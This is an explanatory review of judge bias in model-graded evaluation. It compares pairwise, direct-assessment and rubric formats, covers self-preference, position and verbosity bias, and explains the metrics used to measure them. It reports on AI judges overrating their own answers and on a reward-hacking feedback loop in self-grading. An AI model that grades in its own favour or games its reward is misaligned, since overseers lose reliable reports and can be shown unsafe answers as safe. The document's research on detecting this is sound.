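# Judge bias in pairwise comparison, rubric-based scoring and direct assessment

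## What are the three judging formats, and what is judge bias?

In model-graded evaluation, one language model (the judge) assesses text produced by another (the generator). The method developed around chat assistants, which handle many requests that have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a travel blog post, and human raters are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and made an early systematic study of it. Excluding ties, their GPT-4 judge agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

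Those figures don't show whether the remaining errors are random or favour certain answers. A judge that consistently favours certain answers can rank the wrong model first, even if it does well on average. The size of this bias depends partly on whether the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or checks a single answer against a list of criteria.

### One request, two answers, three formats

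Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants the explanation in exactly two sentences, without commas, and with a mention of scattering. Answer A reads: "Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light. The scattered blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky." Answer B reads: "There is no doubt about this: air molecules, which are tiny, scatter blue light far more than red light. That is the complete explanation and the only correct one." B is worded more confidently, but A is better by the user's criteria because B contains commas. A short program can check this by counting sentences and commas and looking for the word "scatter".

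| Format | What the judge receives | What an accurate judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The request and both answers, in one prompt | "A" |
| Direct assessment | The request and one answer; a separate prompt holds the other answer | A number for each, say 8 for A and 6 for B |
| Rubric-based scoring | The request, one answer and the three requirements as written criteria; then the same for the other answer | Yes, yes, yes for A (3 of 3); yes, no, yes for B (2 of 3) |

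A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, or declares a tie where the prompt allows one, without rating how good either answer is. In Zheng and colleagues' prompt for this format, the judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explains itself briefly, and ends with a letter for A, B or a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one such benchmark, Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each model's output with a baseline answer on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer to the prompt before analysing the two candidates, according to *JudgeBench* (2024), which reused the judge prompt to test other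 models as judges.

Direct assessment is also called single-answer grading, pointwise scoring or absolute scoring. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10, while other studies use scales of 1 to 7 or 1 to 5. Comparing the scores afterwards produces a ranking. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), a report on a language model with 2.9 billion parameters, uses direct assessment in its own evaluation. An output scores 5 for subject-verb agreement if every sentence is correct and 1 if at least 81% of the sentences are wrong.

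Rubric-based scoring replaces the single number with a series of yes/no verdicts on one answer. Some evaluators put all the criteria in one prompt, while others make a separate call for each. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, uses separate calls so that the judge's impression on one criterion does not affect its verdict on the next. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) uses pass/fail criteria written by experts. The experts had to split any criterion that joined several conditions with "and", and the judge had to decide from the criterion and the response alone.

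Criteria often carry different weights. In the usual formula, which *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives, each criterion $i$ has a number of points $p_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i c_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

If the ban on commas is worth 2 points and the other two requirements are worth 1 point each, answer A scores 4/4 and answer B scores 2/4. Points can also be negative, for things an answer should not do. If a fourth criterion, "overstates its certainty", were worth minus 1 and B did this, its score would drop to 1/4. Adding the points assumes that the criteria are independent, as *ExecRubrics* notes, and a judge still has to interpret each criterion.

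### Two meanings of "rubric"

The word "rubric" is ambiguous. It can mean a list of yes/no criteria, like the three requirements above, or a description of what each score on a scale means. *Prometheus* (2023), which trained a model specially for judging, uses the second sense. Its "score rubric" names one quality and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and the judge returns a single integer. By the definitions above, this is direct assessment with a well-described scale, and so is the PARAM-1 example. The second sense is still in use. *iRULER* (2026), a system for revising text with a judge's help, uses rubric tables with columns for scores 4 to 1.

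Educational testing has long used the word "rubric" for both holistic and analytic scoring guides. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow the field's distinctions to sort the literature in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes/no question. They classify MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 open-ended questions, as holistic and the medical benchmark HealthBench as atomic. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows yes/no and graded items in the same rubric.

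From here on, "rubric" means a list of yes/no criteria, with a note wherever a study uses it to mean a described scale. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) calls each criterion a rubric, so the 48,562 rubrics it reports for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations are individual criteria.

### Two choices that look like one

The number of answers in the prompt and whether the prompt spells out criteria are separate decisions. A pairwise prompt can include criteria, though people tend to associate criteria with rubrics. For example, an evaluator can paste the three requirements for the blue-sky answer into a pairwise prompt and have the judge name the answer that better satisfies them.

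Pombal and colleagues gave the same criteria to their pairwise, direct-assessment and rubric judges. The direct-assessment judge saw the full list and returned a fraction such as "2/3" for the whole answer, without a verdict on each item. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, likewise gave their pairwise and direct-assessment judges the same explicit criterion, adherence to formatting instructions. If a study instead compares a bare "which is better?" with a detailed rubric and finds less bias under the rubric, either the criteria or the absence of a rival answer could have reduced the bias, and the data cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

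*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes two ways of judging a pair of answers. In pairwise ranking, the judge picks one of the two answers, while in pairwise scoring it gives each a number. A numerical score therefore does not by itself show that the judge saw only one answer.

### Bias, noise and leniency

A judge is wrong when its verdict differs from the reference verdict, which the evaluator takes as correct. The reference verdict may come from a program, as in the comma example, from humans, or from a panel of judges when nothing better exists. A judge is biased when it departs from the reference more often, or by a larger margin, in favour of some kinds of answer than others.

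Random error and leniency can both look like judge bias. Random error occurs when a judge gives different verdicts on the same material for no stable reason, preferring A on one run and B on the next. It tends to cancel out over many cases. Leniency is a general tendency to score generously. If an accurate judge would give A an 8 and B a 6, a lenient one might give 9 and 7, and A still wins. Raising only B's score, to 9, would make B the winner. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini-3-Flash was lenient, scoring 100 synthetic chatbot conversations 0.17 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1, but its ranking of them still correlated at 0.81 with the reference ranking.

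Leniency can hide a real difference between answers. A rubric judge that passes every answer on the comma rule would score both answers 3 of 3, though it would still treat the two generators alike.

Panels of judges are a common remedy for unreliable verdicts, but they work best on errors that the judges do not share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) illustrates this with ratings of how wordy a text was. Model judges' ratings correlated with the text's actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, so adding more model judges would not bring the ratings closer to the human ones.

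Some tests of bias do not need a reference verdict. The tester alters an answer in a way that should not affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) argues that such a test cannot distinguish a biased verdict from a mistaken one, because a judge can be consistent and wrong both times. Its own measure therefore counts only cases that the judge got right before the alteration.

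### The main kinds of bias

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve, beyond its general leniency. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it more loosely, as favouring one's own outputs over those of other models, and notes the older name "self-enhancement bias". The stricter definition is more useful because a strong model may be right to choose its own answer. If answer A is better than answer B, choosing A is not evidence of self-preference, even when the judge wrote it. Choosing B when the judge wrote B is one error, and the judge shows self-preference if it makes such errors more often for its own answers than for those of unrelated models. The self-preference ratio quantifies this comparison. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, as when Gemma 3 27B overrates answers from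 the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

Position bias is a change in the judge's verdict caused by the order in which it sees things. In pairwise comparison, it means favouring whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers can measure it without an answer key by swapping the two answers and judging them again. The answers themselves haven't changed, so if the winner does, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. Single-answer formats also list criteria or score options in some order, so Rao and Callison-Burch's software shuffles the options.

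Judge bias also includes a preference for longer answers, called verbosity bias, and a similar preference for a confident tone. Tripathi and colleagues call such properties distractor features. A distractor feature changes an answer without changing its quality on the criterion the judge was told to assess, so any resulting change in the evaluation is an error. The phrase "There is no doubt about this" in answer B is a distractor feature because it has no bearing on sentences, commas or scattering.

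*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a longer list of biases, including the bandwagon effect, a pull towards whatever the majority supposedly believes, and fallacy oversight, in which the judge ignores bad reasoning because the final answer is right. Most biases on the list fit the description in *Play Favorites* (2025) of judges favouring superficial characteristics over genuine differences in quality.

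### The first reports

Researchers have reported bias for as long as they have used language models as judges. In May 2023, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* showed that GPT-4 and ChatGPT could contradict themselves when the order of two answers changed, and that GPT-4 did so most often when the answers were close in quality. A month later, Zheng and colleagues drew attention to three biases together.

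"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing the judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time, but only 11% of the time after the researchers renamed the assistants, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A".

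To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the list that added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

Self-preference was the weakest finding of the three. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the bias was real. They explained that a controlled test was difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Much of the later work on self-preference is an attempt to get around that problem.

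Newer judges are less biased, but they still show bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% from several releases of the much stronger MiniMax. Judges released around the same time can also differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, and chance could easily produce the second result. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) repeated all three of the 2023 tests on judges that handle both images and text and still found every bias.

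### What rests on the verdicts

Leaderboards are the most visible use of these judges, and the judge and contestant often come from the same company. Arena-Hard used GPT-4 as its judge and a different version of GPT-4 for its baseline answers, and the first model answers in its public repository came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all made by OpenAI. If a judge favours related models, other companies' models are at a disadvantage. Pombal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 adds about 4 points out of 100 to its own score when it judges HealthBench, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

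Judge bias can do more harm in safety evaluations. HealthBench, for example, includes criteria on whether a chatbot sends people to emergency care when they need it. If a judge wrongly marks such a criterion as met for its own developer's model, a dangerous answer looks safe. If the developer relies on that judge alone, the error may go unnoticed until patients use the model.

Developers increasingly use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, so a biased verdict shapes the next model. One method in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) breaks each task into checklist items and rewards the model for satisfying them. Reward models, which are trained to score answers for this purpose, usually see one answer at a time, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that they too favour longer responses. Training pushes a generator towards whatever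 earns reward, so a judge that scores confident answers too highly will produce a more confident generator, whether or not its answers are right. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when a model grades its own outputs to improve itself, in which it gets steadily better at earning high scores from itself but no better at the task.

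## How can bias be compared between formats that give different verdicts?

If a judge overrates answer B in the earlier blue-sky example, it picks B or calls a tie in pairwise comparison, gives B an 8 instead of a 6 in direct assessment, and answers "yes" instead of "no" on the comma rule in rubric-based scoring. These errors all favour B, but they are in different units, and nobody can say how many points on a ten-point scale equal one wrong pairwise verdict.

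Zheng and colleagues reported GPT-4's self-preference as a difference in win rate, while the HealthBench estimate for GPT-5 is in points on the benchmark's scale, so we can't tell from these figures which format is more biased. To compare the formats, Pombal and colleagues convert every verdict into an ordering of two answers, which all of the formats can produce.

### Turning every verdict into a win, tie or loss

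The conversion works on one prompt and two generators at a time.

1. Score each answer. For a rubric judge, the score is the fraction of criteria it marks as satisfied. For a direct-assessment judge, it is the fraction the judge reports for the whole answer.
2. Compare the two scores and keep only the sign of the difference: +1 if the generator wins, 0 for a tie, −1 if it loses. A pairwise verdict already has this form, so it skips the scoring step.
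3. Do the same with the reference verdicts.
4. Take the cases in which the generator should have lost, and count how often the judge gave it a tie or a win.

The result is the overestimation rate. Write $w_J(G,G',x)$ for judge $J$'s outcome for generator $G$ against an opponent $G'$ on prompt $x$, and $w^*(G,G',x)$ for the reference outcome. Then, over all opponents and prompts,

$$O(J,G)=\frac{\text{number of cases with } w^*=-1 \text{ and } w_J>-1}{\text{number of cases with } w^*=-1}$$

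In the blue-sky example, the reference scores are 3/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so B should lose. A lenient judge makes no error by this measure as long as B still loses. A judge that gives both an 8 makes an error, as does a pairwise judge that calls a tie or a rubric judge that passes both answers on every criterion. The conversion discards the size of the error, so 8.1 against 8 counts the same as 10 against 2.

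An answer can also count as overestimated because the judge scored the other one too low. If a rubric judge correctly gives B 2 of 3 but wrongly fails A on the mention of scattering, the two answers tie, and B counts as overestimated.

To account for position bias in pairwise comparison, Pombal and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped. If the judge picks a winner in one run and calls a tie in the other, the winner stands. If it picks different winners, the result is a tie. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore tie every pair, and its overestimation rate would be 100% for every generator, including itself. Position bias of this kind raises the overestimation rate without producing self-preference.

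### From an error rate to a self-preference ratio

A high overestimation rate on a judge's own answers may only mean that the judge misses a lot of errors. The self-preference ratio corrects for this by dividing the rate on the judge's own outputs by its average rate on unrelated generators:

$$\text{self-preference ratio}(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\dfrac{1}{|S_J|}\displaystyle\sum_{G\in S_J}O(J,G)}$$

Here $S_J$ is the set of generators outside the judge's own family. Leaving the judge's family out of the denominator stops family preference from masking self-preference. To measure family preference, Pombal and colleagues keep the same denominator and use the average rate for the other models in the judge's family as the numerator.

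With a rubric judge, overestimation can also be counted per criterion instead of per pair of answers. The overestimation rate is then the share of a generator's failed criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. Pairwise comparison gives no verdicts on single criteria, so only the pair-based rate can compare all the formats. The criterion-based rate is easier to follow with real numbers, though, because each case is a yes or no.

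The numbers below come from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" that a program can check. The judges saw one criterion at a time.

| Judge | Own failed criteria wrongly passed | Mean rate for unrelated generators | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 52 of 65 (80.0%) | 61.7% | 18.3 | 1.30 | 1.11 to 1.48 |
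| GPT-oss-120B | 21 of 87 (24.1%) | 18.5% | 5.6 | 1.30 | 0.81 to 1.85 |
| GPT-5 | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 7.0 | 1.47 | 0.48 to 2.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 141 of 143 (98.6%) | 95.8% | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.06 |

Qwen3 235B and GPT-oss-120B have the same ratio, but the gap is more than three times as large for Qwen. If Qwen had treated its own failures like those of unrelated models, it would have passed about 40 of the 65, so self-preference added about 12 passes. For GPT-oss-120B, the same calculation gives about 5 extra passes out of 87. Readers need the gap to know how far a score is off, and the ratio alone does not give it.

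GPT-5 has the highest ratio in the table, but the evidence for that ratio is the weakest. GPT-5 fails few criteria, which leaves only 32 cases. It wrongly passes 7 of them, about 2 more than its rate for unrelated models would predict, and the confidence interval runs from well below 1 to above 2.5. Strong generators will often have this problem on easy benchmarks, because the measure only uses their failures.

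Gemma 3 4B's ratio is limited in a different way. The judge passes 95.8% of the criteria that unrelated models fail, so even if it passed all the criteria it fails itself, its ratio would be only 100/95.8, or about 1.04. Its actual ratio of 1.03 is close to that maximum. This low ratio doesn't show that Gemma 3 4B is fair, because the judge hardly detects any failures.

The ceiling affects more than one weak model. Of the nine judges in the study with public weights, eight wrongly pass between 62% and 96% of unrelated models' failures on IFEval, which caps their ratios at values between 1.04 and 1.62. Changing the format can change how many failures a judge misses, and therefore how high its ratio can go. Pombal and colleagues find higher ratios in pairwise comparison than in the other formats, but this result would be easier to interpret alongside the underlying rates for each format.

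### Most of the errors are ties

The overestimation rate counts a loss turned into a tie and a loss turned into a win as the same error. When judges scored IFEval one criterion at a time, however, 88% to 99% of their overestimations were ties, depending on the judge and on whose answers it was scoring. Losses turned into wins made up 11.8% of Qwen3 4B's overestimations of its own answers and 5.5% of its overestimations of other models' answers. For GPT-5, the shares were 2.9% for its own answers and 5.6% for other models' answers. The twelve judges showed no consistent tendency to reverse more results in their own favor.

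Ties are common because IFEval scores are coarse. Each prompt has only one or a few criteria, so a single wrong "yes" often gives the worse answer the same score as the better one. For the worse answer to score higher, the judge would usually have to make another error, such as failing the better answer on a criterion it met.

Whether an error produces a tie or a reversal matters for rankings. Suppose two formats each overestimate 40 losers out of 100, but one turns all 40 losses into ties and the other turns them all into wins. On a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win, the first format's errors add the equivalent of 20 undeserved wins and the second's add 40. The breakdown into ties and reversals covers only single-criterion scoring, so it doesn't rule out that reversals make up a larger share of errors by pairwise judges, who must name a winner unless they choose to call a tie.

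The measure also leaves out pairs that should end in a tie. If two answers satisfy the same number of criteria and the judge picks its own, that looks like self-preference, but the measure does not count it because neither answer should have lost. There could be many such pairs on a benchmark where strong models often satisfy every criterion.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Every step so far has assumed a reference verdict, because a judge that often chooses its own answers may have written the better ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) implicitly uses human judgment as the reference when it defines self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than texts that human annotators find equally good.

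Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured how much self-preference is justified. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, all of which have answers that a program can check. The most informative pairs are those in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. On these pairs, the researchers calculate two quantities:

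$$\text{legitimate share}=P(\text{own answer is correct}\mid\text{judge picks its own answer})$$

$$\text{harmful rate}=P(\text{judge picks its own answer}\mid\text{own answer is wrong})$$

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 96.57% and a harmful rate of 86%. Nearly all of its votes for itself were correct, but when it was wrong and its opponent was right, it usually still voted for itself. Both rates can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong when its opponent is right. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs where only one answer is correct, the judge's own answer is correct in 960 and wrong in 40. If it picks itself in 950 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, its legitimate share is 950/984, or about 97%, and its harmful rate is 34/40, or 85%.

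The harmful rate tended to rise with a model's ability. Chen, Wei and colleagues take this as a warning that more capable models are more confident in their own mistakes. Pombal and colleagues based their overestimation rate on the harmful rate and extended it to other formats.

A judge may also have a high harmful rate because it cannot recognise the correct answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one. The pairs in which its own answer is wrong come from questions it could not solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong one. If the judge votes for the replacement just as readily, authorship does not explain its original vote.

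Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average vote probability of 54.1%, of which 20.0 points remained after subtracting the control, though this rests on only 20 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure fell from 32.9% to −4.7 points, so it gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher vote probability than it gave its own. Results varied by task, and seven of the eleven judges still showed a statistically significant surplus on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark.

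This strongly supports comparing a judge's errors on its own outputs with its errors on others' outputs, as the self-preference ratio does. But the ratio has a looser control, because it averages over everything that unrelated generators got wrong, while Roytburg and colleagues match wrong answers question by question. A strong model's failures may be harder to spot than a weak model's, which would make a strong judge look more biased than it is.

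To check whether the difficulty of the failed criteria explained the result, Pombal and colleagues counted only the HealthBench criteria that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5's ratio changed little, going from 1.26 to 1.30 compared with GPT-oss-120B and from 1.52 to 1.46 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so difficulty does not explain the result, at least in these cases.

### When the reference is a panel of models

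For open-ended requests, often no program can determine which answer should lose. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three models as the reference and calls its combined verdict the gold judgment. The paper's DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers.

One of their comparisons, on the open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval, shows why the subtraction is necessary. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. If the panel is right, Qwen slightly underrated itself. Without the panel's verdicts, Qwen would appear to show mild self-preference, because the Llama model gave it a win rate of only 50.0% on the same answers.

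The reasoning behind the score starts from a simple model of judgment. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let $b$ be the judge's extra credit to itself. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability of winning, so an unbiased judge picks the answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$ and a biased one with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$. The DBG score is the average difference:

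$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma'(\delta)]\cdot\mathbb{E}_x[b]$$

The approximation holds when the bias is small and only weakly related to the quality gap. It removes the direct effect of quality, but quality still has some influence because $\sigma'(\delta)$ is largest when the answers are equally good. A bias of 0.5 raises the win rate by about 12 points between equal answers ($\delta=0$) and by less than 2 points when the judge's answer is much better ($\delta=3$). Two judges with the same bias can therefore get different scores if one is compared with opponents whose answers are closer in quality to its own.

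Chen, Wang and colleagues find that larger models are less biased. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has a DBG score of 41.7%, while the 14B version scores 2.1%. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates, but the two studies use different denominators. The DBG score is averaged over all answers, including the many that a strong model gets right, while the harmful rate is calculated only over cases where the model is wrong. The tasks also differ, so the denominators may not fully explain the discrepancy.

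A panel is a weaker reference than a program. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, the panel and human annotators agreed on the better answer 74% of the time. They gave the stronger model similar overall win rates, 66% and 63%, because many of their disagreements cancelled out. That 3-point difference is still larger than some of the DBG scores in the study, so a DBG score of 2% is weak evidence of bias.

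The choice of panel can also hide self-preference. For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference, so it always included a vote from the family of the judge being tested. Removing that family from the panel raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00, which indicates no self-preference, to 1.26.

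### Three measures, one set of judges

A medical study shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. The same eight models then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question in random order and without model names, scored each from 0 to 5 on five qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

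Two of the measures hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Rank bias is the average place that the seven outside judges give an answer minus the place its own model gives it. Score bias is the own model's average score for the answer minus the outside judges' average score:

$$\text{rank bias}=\bar r_{\text{outside}}-r_{\text{own}}\qquad\qquad\text{score bias}=s_{\text{own}}-\bar s_{\text{outside}}$$

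A positive value means the judge treats its own answer more favourably than the other judges do. The remaining measure, the own-answer win rate, is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points out of 5) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
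| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The most biased judge is GPT-5.6 Sol by rank, Gemini 3.7 Flash by score and Claude Opus 5 by win rate. In the most striking case, GPT-5.6 Terra scores its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges do but ranks them more than two places higher. A judge can do both if it scores all answers harshly. Ansari and colleagues chose rank bias as their main measure because score bias doesn't correct for a judge's general strictness, whereas ranks don't depend on how a judge uses the scale. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did.

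The win rate reflects both bias and answer quality. The Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the group, so they rarely ranked their own first, and a measure based on wins alone would make them look unbiased. The study's second experiment, with 200 simulated consultations, shows the same effect within a single model. The conversations of Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first of eight after two turns and last after eight turns. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout.

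Rank bias also has a ceiling. Claude Opus 5's win rate of 99.4% over seven competitors means it placed itself at 1.04 on average, while the outside judges placed it at about 2.0. It could have moved itself up by only about one place, so its rank bias of 0.97 is almost the maximum. Sol, which the outside judges placed between fourth and fifth, had far more room to move up. The study's conclusion that the size of the bias does not follow answer quality is therefore harder to support for a model this close to the top.

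The effect did not depend on the listed qualities. When Ansari and colleagues removed them and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the average rank bias was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. On a sample of 200 questions, naming the author of every answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

No measure in this study has an independent reference verdict. The outside judges serve as the standard, and the physicians' review is incomplete, so a judge that correctly recognizes the merits of its own answer would look biased if the other seven missed them. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge ran once per condition. The results are not a comparison of direct assessment with ranking, because the judges saw all eight answers when scoring.

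## Do judges favour their own answers more in pairwise comparison?

Judges probably do favour their own answers more in pairwise comparison, though the direct evidence comes from what seems to be the only published experiment comparing self-preference across all three formats. Pombal and colleagues had nine judges assess the same IFEval answers in each format and found self-preference in all three. It was markedly larger in pairwise comparison than in direct assessment and rubric-based scoring, where it was similar.

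### One set of answers, four kinds of verdict

Twelve models answered IFEval's 541 prompts, which contain 834 checkable criteria. The judges were the nine models with public weights: three Gemma models, three Qwen models, two Llama models and GPT-oss-120B. Pombal and colleagues had them judge the answers by pairwise comparison, direct assessment and two versions of rubric-based scoring.

| Format | What the judge sees | What it must return |
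|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Two answers and all the criteria | "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" |
| Direct assessment | One answer and all the criteria | The fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3" |
| Rubric, all criteria at once | One answer and all the criteria | A yes or no for each criterion |
| Rubric, one criterion at a time | One answer and one criterion | A yes or no |

Every prompt included an instruction to return only the verdict. The pairwise prompt also included a guideline that the answer satisfying more criteria should generally win. Each judge saw each pair in both orders.

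Each judge sees the same answers, with the same mistakes, in all four formats. A strong model's hard-to-spot mistakes therefore can't explain a difference between formats, unless they are harder to spot in a side-by-side comparison.

A pairwise judge has more to do before each verdict. For the blue-sky prompt, it must check two answers against three criteria and compare the totals. Direct assessment also combines three checks into one verdict, yet its self-preference was close to that of rubric-based scoring. This suggests that the rival answer affects self-preference more than the extra work does, but the evidence is weak because many IFEval prompts have only one criterion.

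### How large is the difference?

Pombal and colleagues show the pairwise ratios in a chart, and their tables give exact values only for judging one criterion at a time. Those values are still useful as a baseline for the pairwise result. The ratios below count pairs of answers, which is necessary for comparing them with the pairwise format.

| Judge | Pairs ordered correctly | Self-preference ratio | 95% confidence interval | Judged in all four ways |
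|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 1.66 | 1.10 to 2.35 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.20 | 1.08 to 1.30 | Yes |
| Qwen3 235B | 80% | 1.17 | 1.00 to 1.34 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 1.16 | 0.96 to 1.36 | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 1.10 | 1.05 to 1.15 | Yes |
| GPT-oss-120B | 84% | 1.09 | 0.79 to 1.42 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku | 75% | 1.09 | 0.95 to 1.24 | No |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.11 | Yes |
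| Gemma 3 4B | 83% | 1.03 | 0.99 to 1.07 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.11 | Yes |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 1.01 | 0.92 to 1.10 | Yes |

All nine judges in the four-way comparison have ratios above 1, but the average is only 1.08, and only Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B have intervals clearly above 1. Pairwise comparison looks worse than this, but the baseline is so low that a markedly larger bias could still be moderate.

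The ratio also depends on what counts as a case, even when the verdicts are identical. Qwen3 235B has a ratio of 1.30 when each failed criterion counts as a case and 1.17 when each pair of answers does. Comparing a pairwise ratio with a criterion-based one would therefore mix the effect of the format with the effect of the counting.

GPT-5 has the highest ratio in the table and also orders the most pairs correctly, but Pombal and colleagues left it and the two Claude models out of the pairwise comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pairwise comparison increases self-preference in the judges that companies were most likely to pay for. Pombal and colleagues may have left these models out because of cost, since judging all 66 pairs of twelve answers in both orders takes 132 calls per prompt, compared with 12 for direct assessment.

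### Do the error rates agree with the ratio?

A format can have a higher self-preference ratio and still produce fewer errors. Take 100 pairs in which a judge's own answer should lose, and 100 in which an unrelated model's answer should lose. Suppose the judge can't detect the flaws in any of the losing answers.

A rubric judge would pass both answers in each pair on every criterion, so all 200 pairs would end in ties. Every tie counts as an overestimation, so the rate would be 100% for both groups and the ratio would be 1. A pairwise judge that avoids ties might pick its own losing answer 60 times out of 100 and the unrelated model's losing answer 50 times out of 100. Its ratio would be 1.2, even though it would make 110 errors and the rubric judge would make 200.

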